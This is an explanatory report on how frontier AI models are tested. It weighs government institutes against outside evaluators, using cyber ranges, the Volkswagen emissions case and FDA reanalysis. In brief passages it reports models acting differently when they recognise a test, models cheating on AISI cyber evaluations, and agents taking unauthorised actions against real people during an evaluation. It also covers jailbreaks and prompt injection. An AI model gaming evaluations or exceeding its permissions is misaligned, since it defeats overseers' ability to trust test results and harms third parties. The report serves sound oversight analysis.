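# Should an AI regulator test frontier models itself or rely on outside evaluators?

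## What testing a frontier AI model involves and who can do it

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at a given time. Before releasing one, a developer normally runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. The developer then announces that the model is safe enough to release, and the regulator has to decide whether to accept that claim.

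OpenAI reports that its model GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of cyber jailbreak evaluations, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A jailbreak is an attempt to trick a model into giving help that it should refuse. OpenAI chose the requests, ran them and counted the refusals itself, and an official can't tell from the figures alone whether real attackers would use the same tricks.

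*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for having someone other than the developer check a frontier model. Developers cannot foresee every risk of the systems they build, and competition over capability and release dates puts pressure on their safety teams to sign off early. A government can test models itself, rely on outside evaluators, or do both. Outside evaluators are people or organisations that belong to neither the developer nor the oversight body.

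### Designing the test, collecting the evidence, judging the result

Testing a model involves three steps: designing the test, running it and collecting the evidence, and judging what the evidence means. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), a study led from Oxford, uses this division to consider who should do each step. A test of cyber-attack ability shows what each step requires.

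A test designer starts from a threat, such as an intruder in a company's network, and builds something for the model to attack. Often this is a cyber range, a simulated network of computers, services and weaknesses. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, spent five months designing, building and securing a range called Zero Energy. In AISI's earlier ranges, the designers had planted a weak path for the model to find. They planted none in Zero Energy, so a model had to find a way in that nobody had created on purpose.

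Design choices like this one largely determine what a result can show. GPT-6 Astra broke into Zero Energy in all 11 runs that finished. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private evaluator Irregular, covers the same model on different tests, including a suite that uses real software and hardware. On that suite, the model's success rate was 39% on the challenges Irregular rates as Hard, and it solved none of the Elite ones. An official who saw only one of these results would form a rather different view of the model depending on which one it was.

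Testers collect evidence by running the model, usually many times, and recording what it does. They have to decide how much computing to pay for. In an earlier test, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, AISI found that models kept making progress as it raised their budget, up to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes). A tester with less money could therefore underestimate what a well-funded attacker could do with the model.

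The tester also decides whether to leave the safeguards on. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes runs with the cyber safeguards disabled, which measure what the models can do if the protections fail, not what an ordinary user could get from the public product. OpenAI's 91.5% figure concerns the protections themselves. The official needs both kinds of evidence, because a model that refuses most hacking requests can still be capable of breaking into a hardened network.

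For Zero Energy, evidence from outside OpenAI was judged against the company's own risk scale. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has "High" and "Critical" ratings for cybersecurity risk, according to SiliconANGLE. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical, and AISI said that its results supported that rating for both Astra models.

The judge must also decide how much flaws in the evidence matter. For example, a setup error on Zero Energy had given the models extra starting access. Failures are even harder to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the range, and a failure can mean either that a model lacks the ability or that the tester did not draw it out.

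### How far inside the model the tester can see

With black-box access, a tester can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. This is still more access than a customer gets. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) count several privileges as black-box access, including reading the model's written reasoning, switching off its safety filters and using a version never trained to refuse. A tester can run a cyber-range test with black-box access if the developer provides that version.

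Grey-box access lets a tester see part of the model's inner workings. The tester might see the probability that the model gives to each possible next word, and so can estimate directly how likely a dangerous answer is, while a black-box tester would have to ask the same question many times. Charnock and colleagues also count some further training of the model as grey-box access. Training the model on the tester's own examples can reveal an ability that the developer's safety training has hidden.

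White-box access is full access to a model, including its activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) and its gradients, which show how a small change to an input or to the model would change the result. Gradients let a tester search for failures systematically instead of guessing at prompts.

Researchers disagree about how much access an audit needs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, point out that there are far too many possible inputs to test, so black-box testers rely on hunches about what to try and can miss backdoors and rare failures. They also cannot examine a safety filter separately from the model behind it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any audit because it yields concrete evidence about how the actual system behaves. These positions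 are compatible, because a dangerous answer obtained through black-box testing is good evidence of danger, but a clean result, which developers usually want to cite, is weak evidence of safety.

Casper and colleagues add a further category, "outside-the-box" access, which covers information about how the developer built and deployed the model, including source code, training data, documentation, and internal test results. An evaluator with this access can see what the developer has already tried and focus on the gaps in that testing.

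Developers have reasons to limit evaluators' access. An evaluator may be able to work out a model's size and architecture from word probabilities alone, and white-box access could in principle let someone reconstruct parts of the model. Casper and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the tester can run any procedure on the model through the developer's servers but cannot copy it. Actual access was well short of that at the end of 2025, when, according to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators had only black-box access and a few government institutes had tried deeper access.

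Papers also define these labels differently. Casper and colleagues count retraining the model as a white-box technique. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating incidents, uses "grey-box" for access to a deployed system's logs and instructions, but not to the model's internals. An official negotiating for "grey-box access" would do well to list what that access includes.

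### Different tests, different skills

Cyber ranges are one of several kinds of test. Some tests examine the model, and others examine the company that develops it. The table uses Stein and colleagues' categories but omits systemic-impact studies.

| Test | What the tester does | Skills | Typical access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Runs a fixed set of questions or tasks and scores the answers | Machine-learning engineering | Black-box, mostly automated |
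| Expert adversarial testing | Tries to draw out dangerous abilities or get past safeguards | Knowledge of the field at risk, such as biology or hacking, plus machine learning | Black-box for simple versions, grey- or white-box for thorough ones |
| Security audit | Checks whether outsiders or staff could steal or tamper with the model | Computer and physical security | Inspection of systems and premises |
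| Governance audit | Checks how the company identifies risks and who answers for them | Compliance and risk management | Internal documents |

An organisation that is good at one type of evaluation in the table may be useless at another. Accountants and compliance firms already do work similar to governance audits in other industries, and many engineers can run a benchmark. Adversarial testing is the hardest to staff. Stein and colleagues assume that a single threat could occupy up to a dozen people. Adversarial testing is also the most sensitive, because a successful test for weapons knowledge may give the tester dangerous instructions.

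### Who can do the testing

Four kinds of tester are available.

A **public body** can test models with its own staff. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre (renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026), examined the hacking abilities of Moonshot AI's model Kimi K3 and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Public testers answer to the public and can hold security clearances, but a government department cannot quickly add staff when several models need testing at the same time.

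**An evaluator appointed by a public body** brings specialist skills and must satisfy the government, rather than the developer, to win its next contract. But tendering takes time, and Stein and colleagues warn that many such auditors in other industries have conflicts of interest, for instance because they also sell consulting.

**An evaluator chosen and paid by the developer** can usually start sooner, but it has a reason to be lenient because the developer decides whether to hire it again. Some evaluators fit this description only in part. For example, a non-profit may take no fee but still need the developer's permission to see an unreleased model. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

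**The developer's own staff** know the model best and have full access to it, but they work for the company that wants to release it.

A government can give each step of testing to a different tester. The private security firm SpecterOps helped AISI build Zero Energy, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI ran the models, and OpenAI had written the threshold. Older industries divide the work too. For cybersecurity at American nuclear plants, Stein and colleagues found that public and private parties all help develop the audits, public bodies and the companies' own staff collect the evidence, and public bodies judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body supervises them. A government short of engineers could let others run the tests and make the final judgement itself, although it would still need a few people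 able to spot a bad test.

### Regulators and testing institutes

Not every public body that tests models is a regulator. A regulator can legally compel a company to hand over information and can punish one that breaks the rules. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, is a regulator. A testing institute may have no such powers. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the institute as a research organisation within a government department. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute cannot legally compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill.

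This may change. In October 2026 the British government proposed a clause that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms, as Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. A month later, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, still listed statutory powers for model access, independent verification of safety claims and a "power to stop" among the gaps in the country's arrangements.

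The difference matters most when a test finds a problem. An institute without powers can publish its findings or warn ministers, but the developer decides what to do. A regulator without testers can demand the developer's test results and penalise a company that withholds them, but it needs someone else to judge whether the results are sound.

### Capture, expertise and speed

Three criteria help in comparing the possible arrangements.

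*Capture* occurs when an overseer or tester bends its decisions toward the interests of those it oversees, or of politicians. Payment is the most obvious cause, but a public institute that needs a company's permission to see its next model also risks losing that access if it offends the company. A minister who wants an AI company to invest in the country could also pressure the institute.

*Expertise* means having the people, equipment and knowledge to design a hard test, draw out the model's full ability and read the result correctly. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can build and keep this expertise at scale, and they favour private auditors under public oversight. The difficulty is real, although several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models and so have a stake in the answer.

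*Speed* is the time a tester needs, including the time to build the test, to reach a judgement that someone can still act on. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days in November 2026, before its release. The range it used had taken five months to prepare, and the Astra models solved it the first time AISI tried them. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

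## Regulators that test in their own laboratories

A regulator that has its own laboratory and can block sales doesn't depend on a company's goodwill as AISI does. It can check the company's claim and keep the product off the market if the claim fails. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has regulated car exhaust this way since the 1970s, but its staff failed for years to notice that Volkswagen had built diesel cars to cheat on the official test.

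### How a car gets its certificate

Manufacturers test their own cars first. Each year they send the results to the EPA and apply for a certificate for every "test group", a set of models that share an engine and emission controls. *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018), an audit by the agency's Office of Inspector General, describes the procedure. The car has to meet the limits on five standard test cycles, each a fixed schedule of speeds. On the oldest, which imitates city driving, the car runs on rollers for 1,874 seconds, about half an hour, while equipment collects the exhaust in bags. The others imitate highway driving, aggressive driving, hot days with the air conditioning on, and cold weather.

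The manufacturer must also disclose any part of the design, including software, that changes how the emission controls work in response to conditions such as speed or temperature. The law allows some of these features, for example to protect the engine from damage. A feature that weakens the controls in normal driving without a permitted reason is a "defeat device", and the EPA will not certify a car that has one.

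EPA officials then choose some cars for a back-check, a repeat test by a second party on a sample of cases, at the agency's laboratory in Ann Arbor, Michigan. *US: Compliance and Enforcement*, an undated reference page, puts the sample at about 15% of test groups. Officials pick two-thirds of the sample at random and the rest for a specific reason, usually new technology. After reviewing all the results, the EPA issues or refuses the certificate that the manufacturer needs to sell the car in the United States.

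So the regulator designs the test and judges the result, but the company produces most of the evidence. The same is true after sale. Manufacturers must test customers' cars at low and high mileage and report the results, while the EPA borrows and tests about 150 privately owned vehicles a year, according to its page *Private Vehicle Testing*. California's own regulator, the California Air Resources Board, has a laboratory at El Monte and issues its own approvals, but it relies on the EPA to check manufacturers' results before certification.

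### Volkswagen's software

Volkswagen later pleaded guilty to US criminal charges and agreed a statement of facts with the Justice Department that describes how the cheating began. In 2006 its engineers were designing a diesel engine for the American market. The US was about to tighten its limits on nitrogen oxides, which contribute to respiratory illness. Supervisors realised that they could not design an engine that met the new limits and also attracted enough customers, so engineers borrowed an idea from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, and wrote software to detect the official test.

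The EPA publishes its test cycles, so the engineers knew what driving pattern to look for. When the software detected that pattern, it ran the car in a mode that met the NOx limit. On the road, it switched to a mode with much weaker controls. When some engineers objected that autumn, a supervisor told them to go ahead and, in substance, not to get caught.

In 2012 hardware started to fail in Volkswagen customers' cars. Engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put stress on the exhaust system. They made the software detect tests more precisely by also using the angle of the steering wheel, which the driver does not turn during a test on rollers. Volkswagen installed the update when cars already on the road came in for maintenance, and employees told regulators that it was an improvement.

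### Measurements on the road

Tests in Europe had already found high NOx emissions from diesels on the road when the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-governmental organisation, commissioned road tests of American diesels. According to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the West Virginia University team that ran the tests, the ICCT wanted to show European legislators that low emissions were feasible. It was not looking for fraud. The project was cheap. Slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) list an award of about $69,387, against a proposed budget of $193,662 with several options.

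The team put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars, two of them Volkswagens, and drove them on five routes in California. It also took the two Volkswagens to the state's own laboratory at El Monte and ran them through the standard city cycle. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, reported these results:

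| Car | NOx on the road, compared with the US limit | NOx on California's rollers |
|---|---|---|
| First Volkswagen | 15 to 35 times the limit | 0.022 g/km, below the limit |
| Second Volkswagen | 5 to 20 times the limit | 0.016 g/km, below the limit |
| Third car | At or below the limit, except on a hilly rural route (about 10 times) | Not tested |

The team had ruled out some innocent explanations. None of the cars showed a fault code. Cold engines emit more NOx, but the road tests started with warm engines, which should if anything have lowered the readings. Still, Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to the three cars they had tested, and they could not tell from their measurements why the two Volkswagens behaved so differently on the road.

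### From the road tests to the admission

Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014. Supervisors decided to appear cooperative while hiding the software. When California's regulators, working with the EPA, asked for an explanation, Volkswagen blamed driving patterns and technical problems. In December 2014 it announced a voluntary recall. California's engineers tested repaired cars in the laboratory and on the road, found that the recall had helped only a little, and asked more specific questions.

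The regulators then threatened not to certify Volkswagen's 2016 diesels. This got the attention of senior people, and on 27 July 2015 employees briefed supervisors in Germany. The supervisors still decided to conceal the cheating, and on 18 August they approved a script for a meeting with California's regulators the next day. At that meeting an employee disobeyed instructions and explained that some cars treated their emissions differently on test rollers than on the road. On 3 September 2015 Volkswagen formally admitted to both agencies that it had installed a defeat device.

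The EPA and California made the case public on 18 September. *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* reported NOx emissions of up to 40 times the standard and covered about 482,000 cars. The EPA also refused to certify the 2016 diesels, as the Congressional Research Service notes. Volkswagen eventually agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

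The West Virginia team could not have obtained this result alone. It had no right to see Volkswagen's software or question its engineers, and Volkswagen could have kept disputing the measurements for years. But the company needed a new certificate from regulators for each model year.

The power to refuse approval is worth little if the regulator has no good test. In January 2015 California told Volkswagen that it would not approve the 2016 versions of its larger cars with 3.0-litre engines until Audi, which made the engines, confirmed that they did not have the same problem. Audi gave a false assurance on 24 March, and California approved the cars the next day.

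In a letter of 2 November 2015, *Defeat Device Screening*, the California Air Resources Board told Volkswagen that it had run an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg on non-standard test cycles and seen the behaviour that the company had admitted to in its smaller cars. EPA and Canadian government tests on similar cars produced the same result. The EPA's timeline, *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, lists emissions of up to nine times the standard. Volkswagen denied on 2 November that the engines contained forbidden software, but Audi conceded a defeat device on 19 November. Official laboratories had found this device with their own tests, although by then they knew what to look for.

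### Why the official laboratories missed it

The EPA gave its inspector general three reasons for missing the original device. Diesels were a very small share of American cars and did not seem to merit special attention. Volkswagen had not disclosed the software. And the agency's back-checks used only the standard test cycles, during which the software turned the emissions controls on.

The last reason matters most for anyone designing a testing regime. The West Virginia team measured the same gases as the Ann Arbor laboratory, but under different conditions. Testing more cars at Ann Arbor would not have helped, because every car would have passed. More accurate instruments would not have helped either. The laboratory had held an international accreditation for the quality of its data since 2012, according to the EPA's page *Vehicle and Engine Emissions Testing*, and there is no sign that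 its measurements were wrong.

The other two reasons are weaker. Outside experts told the EPA Office of Inspector General that no clear red flag had pointed to fraud, but the EPA had been bringing defeat-device cases since 1973, including one in 1974 against Volkswagen for failing to disclose two devices on about 25,000 cars. Requiring companies to disclose their own cheating is a poor way to find it. Roadside sensors in Colorado had also recorded unusual emissions from Volkswagens before the West Virginia study, but analysts recognised the anomaly only when they later re-examined the data. The inspector general did not examine the EPA's pre-2015 controls, so the official explanation of the failure is largely the EPA's own.

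Since September 2015 the EPA has added "special testing", which consists of variations on the standard cycles, new cycles and measurements on the road. It told manufacturers to expect the extra tests but not what they would be. In January 2017 it accused Fiat Chrysler of using an illegal defeat device in diesel Jeeps and Ram trucks. The agency's inspector general found the new controls effective, but also found that they had put more pressure on compliance staff, whose numbers had not grown as applications increased. The inspector general recommended written procedures for special testing, partly so that the agency would not drop it when budgets were tight.

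AI models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found that models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned that they were being evaluated.

### European type approval of the same cars

Volkswagen sold far more of these diesels in Europe, where a manufacturer could apply to the approval authority of any EU country and approval in one was valid in all. The authority normally left the emissions tests to a technical service, a testing organisation that either ran the tests or watched the manufacturer run them. The manufacturer chose and paid the technical service, which therefore had a commercial reason to keep the manufacturer happy. National authorities also had some reason to be accommodating, since a manufacturer could take its next application to another country.

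The software beat the standard laboratory test on both continents, though, so public laboratories running that test did no better than private ones at catching the cheating. EU law also banned defeat devices. The American and European arrangements differed more in what regulators could do afterwards. American regulators issued certificates annually and could withhold the next one. A European approval did not need annual renewal, and only the country that had granted it could withdraw it. The European Commission could not fine the manufacturer or order a recall itself.

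Before the scandal, a Commission working group was already preparing to add road tests to type approval. Its members supplied almost all the European data in a report by the ICCT (2014) on road emissions from 15 diesel cars. From September 2017 new models had to pass a road test, although the rules at first allowed them to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for NOx.

Under a 2018 EU regulation, in force for new approvals since September 2020, national authorities must now test a minimum number of cars already on the market. The Commission can also test cars, order recalls across the EU and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle. Technical services still do much of the testing before approval, so the EU has mostly added public checks to delegated testing rather than moving the testing into a government laboratory like the one in Ann Arbor.

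### Reanalysing the company's data

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally relies on clinical trials that a drug's developer runs and pays for, because repeating a large trial would take years and expose more patients to an unproven drug. But its own staff check the results rather than relying on the developer's summary. The company submits data on individual patients, and FDA statisticians rerun the main analyses. They also try other reasonable choices, such as a different way of handling patients who dropped out, to see whether the result still holds. FDA doctors read the records of individual patients who died or had serious side effects.

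Reviewing a trial's full data can expose selective reporting. In 2000 a medical journal published a trial of the painkiller celecoxib that appeared to show fewer stomach and bowel complications than with older drugs. The article covered only the first six months of treatment, although the trial ran longer. FDA reviewers had the data for the whole period and found no significant advantage on the serious ulcer complications that the trial was designed to measure. They did not have to run a trial of their own to discover this, which even an expert could not have learned from the article.

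Reanalysis is much less useful when the data are false. In May 2019 the FDA approved Zolgensma, a gene therapy for a rare muscle-wasting disease in young children. About a month later the manufacturer, AveXis, told the agency that some of the data from tests on mice had been manipulated. The company had known before the approval, and the FDA's reviewers had not spotted it. The agency still considered the evidence from human trials good enough to keep the product on the market. To reduce the risk of false data, FDA inspectors compare submitted data with the original patient records, but they can visit only a sample of trial sites. Even accurate data don't show what the trial didn't study, such as what happens to patients who take a drug for ten years.

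An AI regulator could use the same method on a developer's safety tests. To verify OpenAI's 91.5% refusal figure, the regulator's staff would ask for every request and answer, recount the refusals and check whether the company had left out any runs. This would take far less computing than repeating the tests, but it would not reveal a jailbreak that OpenAI's staff had never tried, because finding one requires running the model.

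## Government AI testing institutes in Britain and the United States

Britain and the United States each have a government institute whose staff test frontier models themselves. Both governments announced their institutes in November 2023, and neither has given its institute the power to demand a model from a developer or to stop a release. Even so, Britain's AISI has become one of the main public sources of evidence on frontier models. America's CAISI has about an eighth of AISI's funding and no permanent director, and it has stopped publishing its reports.

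### How AISI gets access to models

Rishi Sunak's government created a Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023 with an initial £100 million. It turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute that November, during an international summit at Bletchley Park, and a later government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024. By October 2026 it had more than 100 technical specialists, according to a statement to Parliament by AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*. Its budget is roughly $80 million a year, according to an Associated Press comparison with the American centre.

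Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has to negotiate access with each company. *Updates on AISI's work*, an index of its publications, shows how these relationships grew. By February 2024, the institute had begun testing models before their release. Late that year, it worked with its American counterpart on pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. It has since described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaboration, signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind, and agreed to work with Microsoft on evaluating high-risk capabilities and testing safeguards.

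Under these arrangements, the company decides which version of a model the institute sees and when. In spring 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before its release. Anthropic later gave the institute a newer checkpoint (a saved version of the same model), which performed better on cyber tests and was the first to complete both cyber ranges AISI was then using. An official who had relied on the first test would have underestimated the model, and AISI could correct the estimate only because Anthropic supplied the newer checkpoint.

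The institute can test a model without permission if its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are available to download. In July 2026 it reported that two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. These tests are useful for planning defences, but they come too late to affect the decision to release the models.

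### What AISI does itself and what it pays for

AISI's own staff test models' cyber, chemical and biological abilities. They also try to break developers' safeguards, study how well chatbots persuade people, and check whether a model would sabotage AI safety research. In February 2026 they published an automated method for finding universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems. A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests. Another team tests the systems that AI companies use internally to monitor their own models.

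The institute pays outsiders mostly for research and help designing tests. It has offered bounties for new evaluations and grants of up to £200,000 for work on AI's wider effects on society. The Alignment Project, a funding scheme it runs with partners, had raised £27 million by February 2026 and chosen its first 60 research projects. Irregular, the private evaluator, worked with AISI on a study of how much computing power a cyber test needs, and SpecterOps helped with Zero Energy.

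When AISI runs tests in-house, a model may be able to tell that it is on the institute's computers and could then behave differently, as Volkswagen's cars did in EPA emissions tests. In April 2026 AISI's engineers put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, into a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and took some steps to hide where it was. The agent still worked out the institute's name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. This doesn't show that any model has behaved differently because it recognized AISI's computers.

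Models also cheat on tests, and in July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds a shortcut to the answer can pass a hacking test without the skill the test is meant to measure, so staff have to read the records of what the model did as well as count the passes. AISI has published software to help evaluators read these records.

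The most serious problem came in the summer of 2026, when AI agents in a routine AISI cyber evaluation took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute later examined why one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software or suppliers it relies on. Kanishka Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament about the incident and similar ones at OpenAI and Anthropic. On 1 October AISI described the security changes it had made since and the work that remained. A government that tests dangerous abilities on its own computers has to be able to contain the models, and one of the best-resourced public testers in the world failed to do so in this case.

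### The Zero Energy results

AISI's simulated network attacks show what such an institute can produce. Its earlier range, The Last Ones, simulated a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. When AISI first tested Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model became the first to finish the whole attack. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

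Zero Energy, a simulated network, has stronger security controls than The Last Ones. AISI gave the models access to it, let them work without human help, and checked whether they had compromised it. It planned 12 runs each for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's last run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol served as a control.

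| Model | Range | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The median run cost $168. A dozen runs at that price would cost about $2,000, so almost all of the expense was in the five months of work on the range.

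If the 12 runs were independent, 12 successes rule out a true success rate below about 78% at the usual 95% confidence level. But that figure applies only to this network under these conditions, three of which favoured the model: the safeguards were off, the setup error gave the model a head start, and no security team was watching the network. A real company's staff might have noticed an intruder during those five hours and cut it off.

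The error is the hardest of these to assess, because the success rate doesn't show how the models would have done without it. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures provide a little evidence. If Sol had the same head start, extra access alone was not enough to break in, and the newer models must have contributed something that Sol could not. It seems fair to conclude, as AISI did, that the two Astra models could compromise a more secure network without human help and that cyber ability had advanced rapidly since April.

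### Britain's proposed powers

AISI still had no legal powers in November 2026, but the government had started to legislate on AI incidents. On 12 October, ministers said in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that they would explore strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities. The government tabled an amendment a week later.

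This amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith, who opposes it, reads it as a power to make developers anywhere in the world test their models and to punish those that refuse. On her reading, a foreign developer could come under the bill as a "critical supplier" if a British energy company or data centre used its model. Both accounts may be right, since a clause drafted for investigating incidents can be broad enough to allow compulsory testing and penalties too.

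The government plans to settle the details later, through secondary legislation and consultation with industry. Smith describes powers for the government in general, so it isn't clear that AISI would be the body to use them.

Smith's main objection is that new rules could lead American and Chinese companies to keep their models out of Britain, which depends on them because it has no developer of general-purpose models of its own. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the US, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. The worry is reasonable, but the British figure is weak evidence against compulsory testing because Britain had no compulsory testing when those delays occurred.

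For now, ministers can only ask developers to withhold unsafe systems. In the October announcement, the Cabinet Office quoted Narayan's message to developers: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system."

### CAISSI's money, leadership and silence

The American centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement standards. Anthropic and OpenAI signed voluntary agreements in August 2024 to let it test their models. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in autumn 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

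The centre has produced useful results. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Agents built on the most secure of these were about 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had inserted into their work. In July 2026 the centre and AISI found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability.

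In February 2025 the US institute chose Scale AI, a private company, as its first approved outside evaluator. A developer could have Scale test a model and then decide whether to share the results with the government. This saves the institute's small staff a good deal of work, but Scale may not be a neutral tester. It sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, and in June 2025 Meta, which builds frontier models, bought 49% of the company.

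An Associated Press investigation by Garance Burke, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), describes the US centre as being in poor shape by November 2026. The centre gets $10 million a year. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed.

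By then OpenAI had also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. This suggests the company was willing to accept some scrutiny, though a developer may prefer a well-funded tester without powers to a regulator that can block its products.

More recently, the administration asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke anonymously. The White House did not answer the reporter's specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that the executive branch could politicise judgements on matters such as cybersecurity and bioweapons, and that officials could alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, told the reporter that she hoped to see nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts in such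 institutions.

Others reply that being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, since a centre with $10 million and an acting director has little influence to lose. But prominence would not help the public much if the reports remained unpublished. People cannot tell whether the White House has softened a finding without seeing what the testers wrote, and at present there are no reports to compare. The new reporting line probably did not cause the lack of published reports, since Congress was already asking about it in August.

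### Executive Order 14409

While CAISI was losing its leaders, the White House gave an important part of the testing to an intelligence agency. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary procedure for models with advanced cyber abilities.

The procedure starts with classified benchmarks that measure how well a model can carry out cyber operations. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect sensitive government networks, sets the score at which a model counts as a concern and decides whether a particular model has reached it. If it has, the developer can choose to give the government access to the model for up to 30 days.

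Secret benchmarks have an advantage over a published test like the EPA's because a developer can't train a model on questions it has never seen. The NSA also has hackers on its staff, which few civilian agencies can match. But outside researchers can't check whether the benchmarks are any good or whether the agency applied its threshold consistently. Cyber benchmarks are also a poor measure of other dangers, so a model could fall below the NSA's threshold and still give useful help to someone making a biological weapon.

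A government could run a model on an existing range within the 30-day maximum, but if it discovered a new kind of risk during that period, it would not have time to build another range like Zero Energy.

It is unclear how voluntary the arrangement is in practice. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls it a "de facto" licensing system. A developer that sells to the government, or expects to need its help, may feel unable to refuse a request from the NSA. But a company under informal pressure lacks the protections of a licensing law, such as published criteria and a right of appeal. By mid-October the administration had still not released the framework, and Conner could not establish which models it covered or who had access to it.

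In September 2026, after reports of AI systems escaping their developers' control, Trump issued another order on AI and reached a voluntary safety accord with leading AI companies. He asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". The administration has not explained how it will check whether they comply, which leaves testing largely to the developers' own staff. The White House told the Associated Press that Trump had also established a Super Intelligence Force and asked his council of science advisers for a report on AI's risks.

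### Testing without power over the developer

Neither institute can compel a developer to do anything, so the lack of legal powers can't explain why AISI publishes so much more than CAISI. Money, stable staffing and political support probably matter more. Even if a law gave CAISI access to every frontier model, it would still lack the staff to test them. AISI could also lose its advantages, because it is part of a government department and a future minister could cut its budget or discourage it from publishing, much as CAISI's fortunes changed within a year.

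The lack of powers does affect which models get tested. All three models in AISI's December report came from OpenAI. AISI expects to test other companies' models, but for now an official can't use Zero Energy to tell whether OpenAI's rivals have equally capable models. The EPA doesn't have this problem because it picks the cars it checks.

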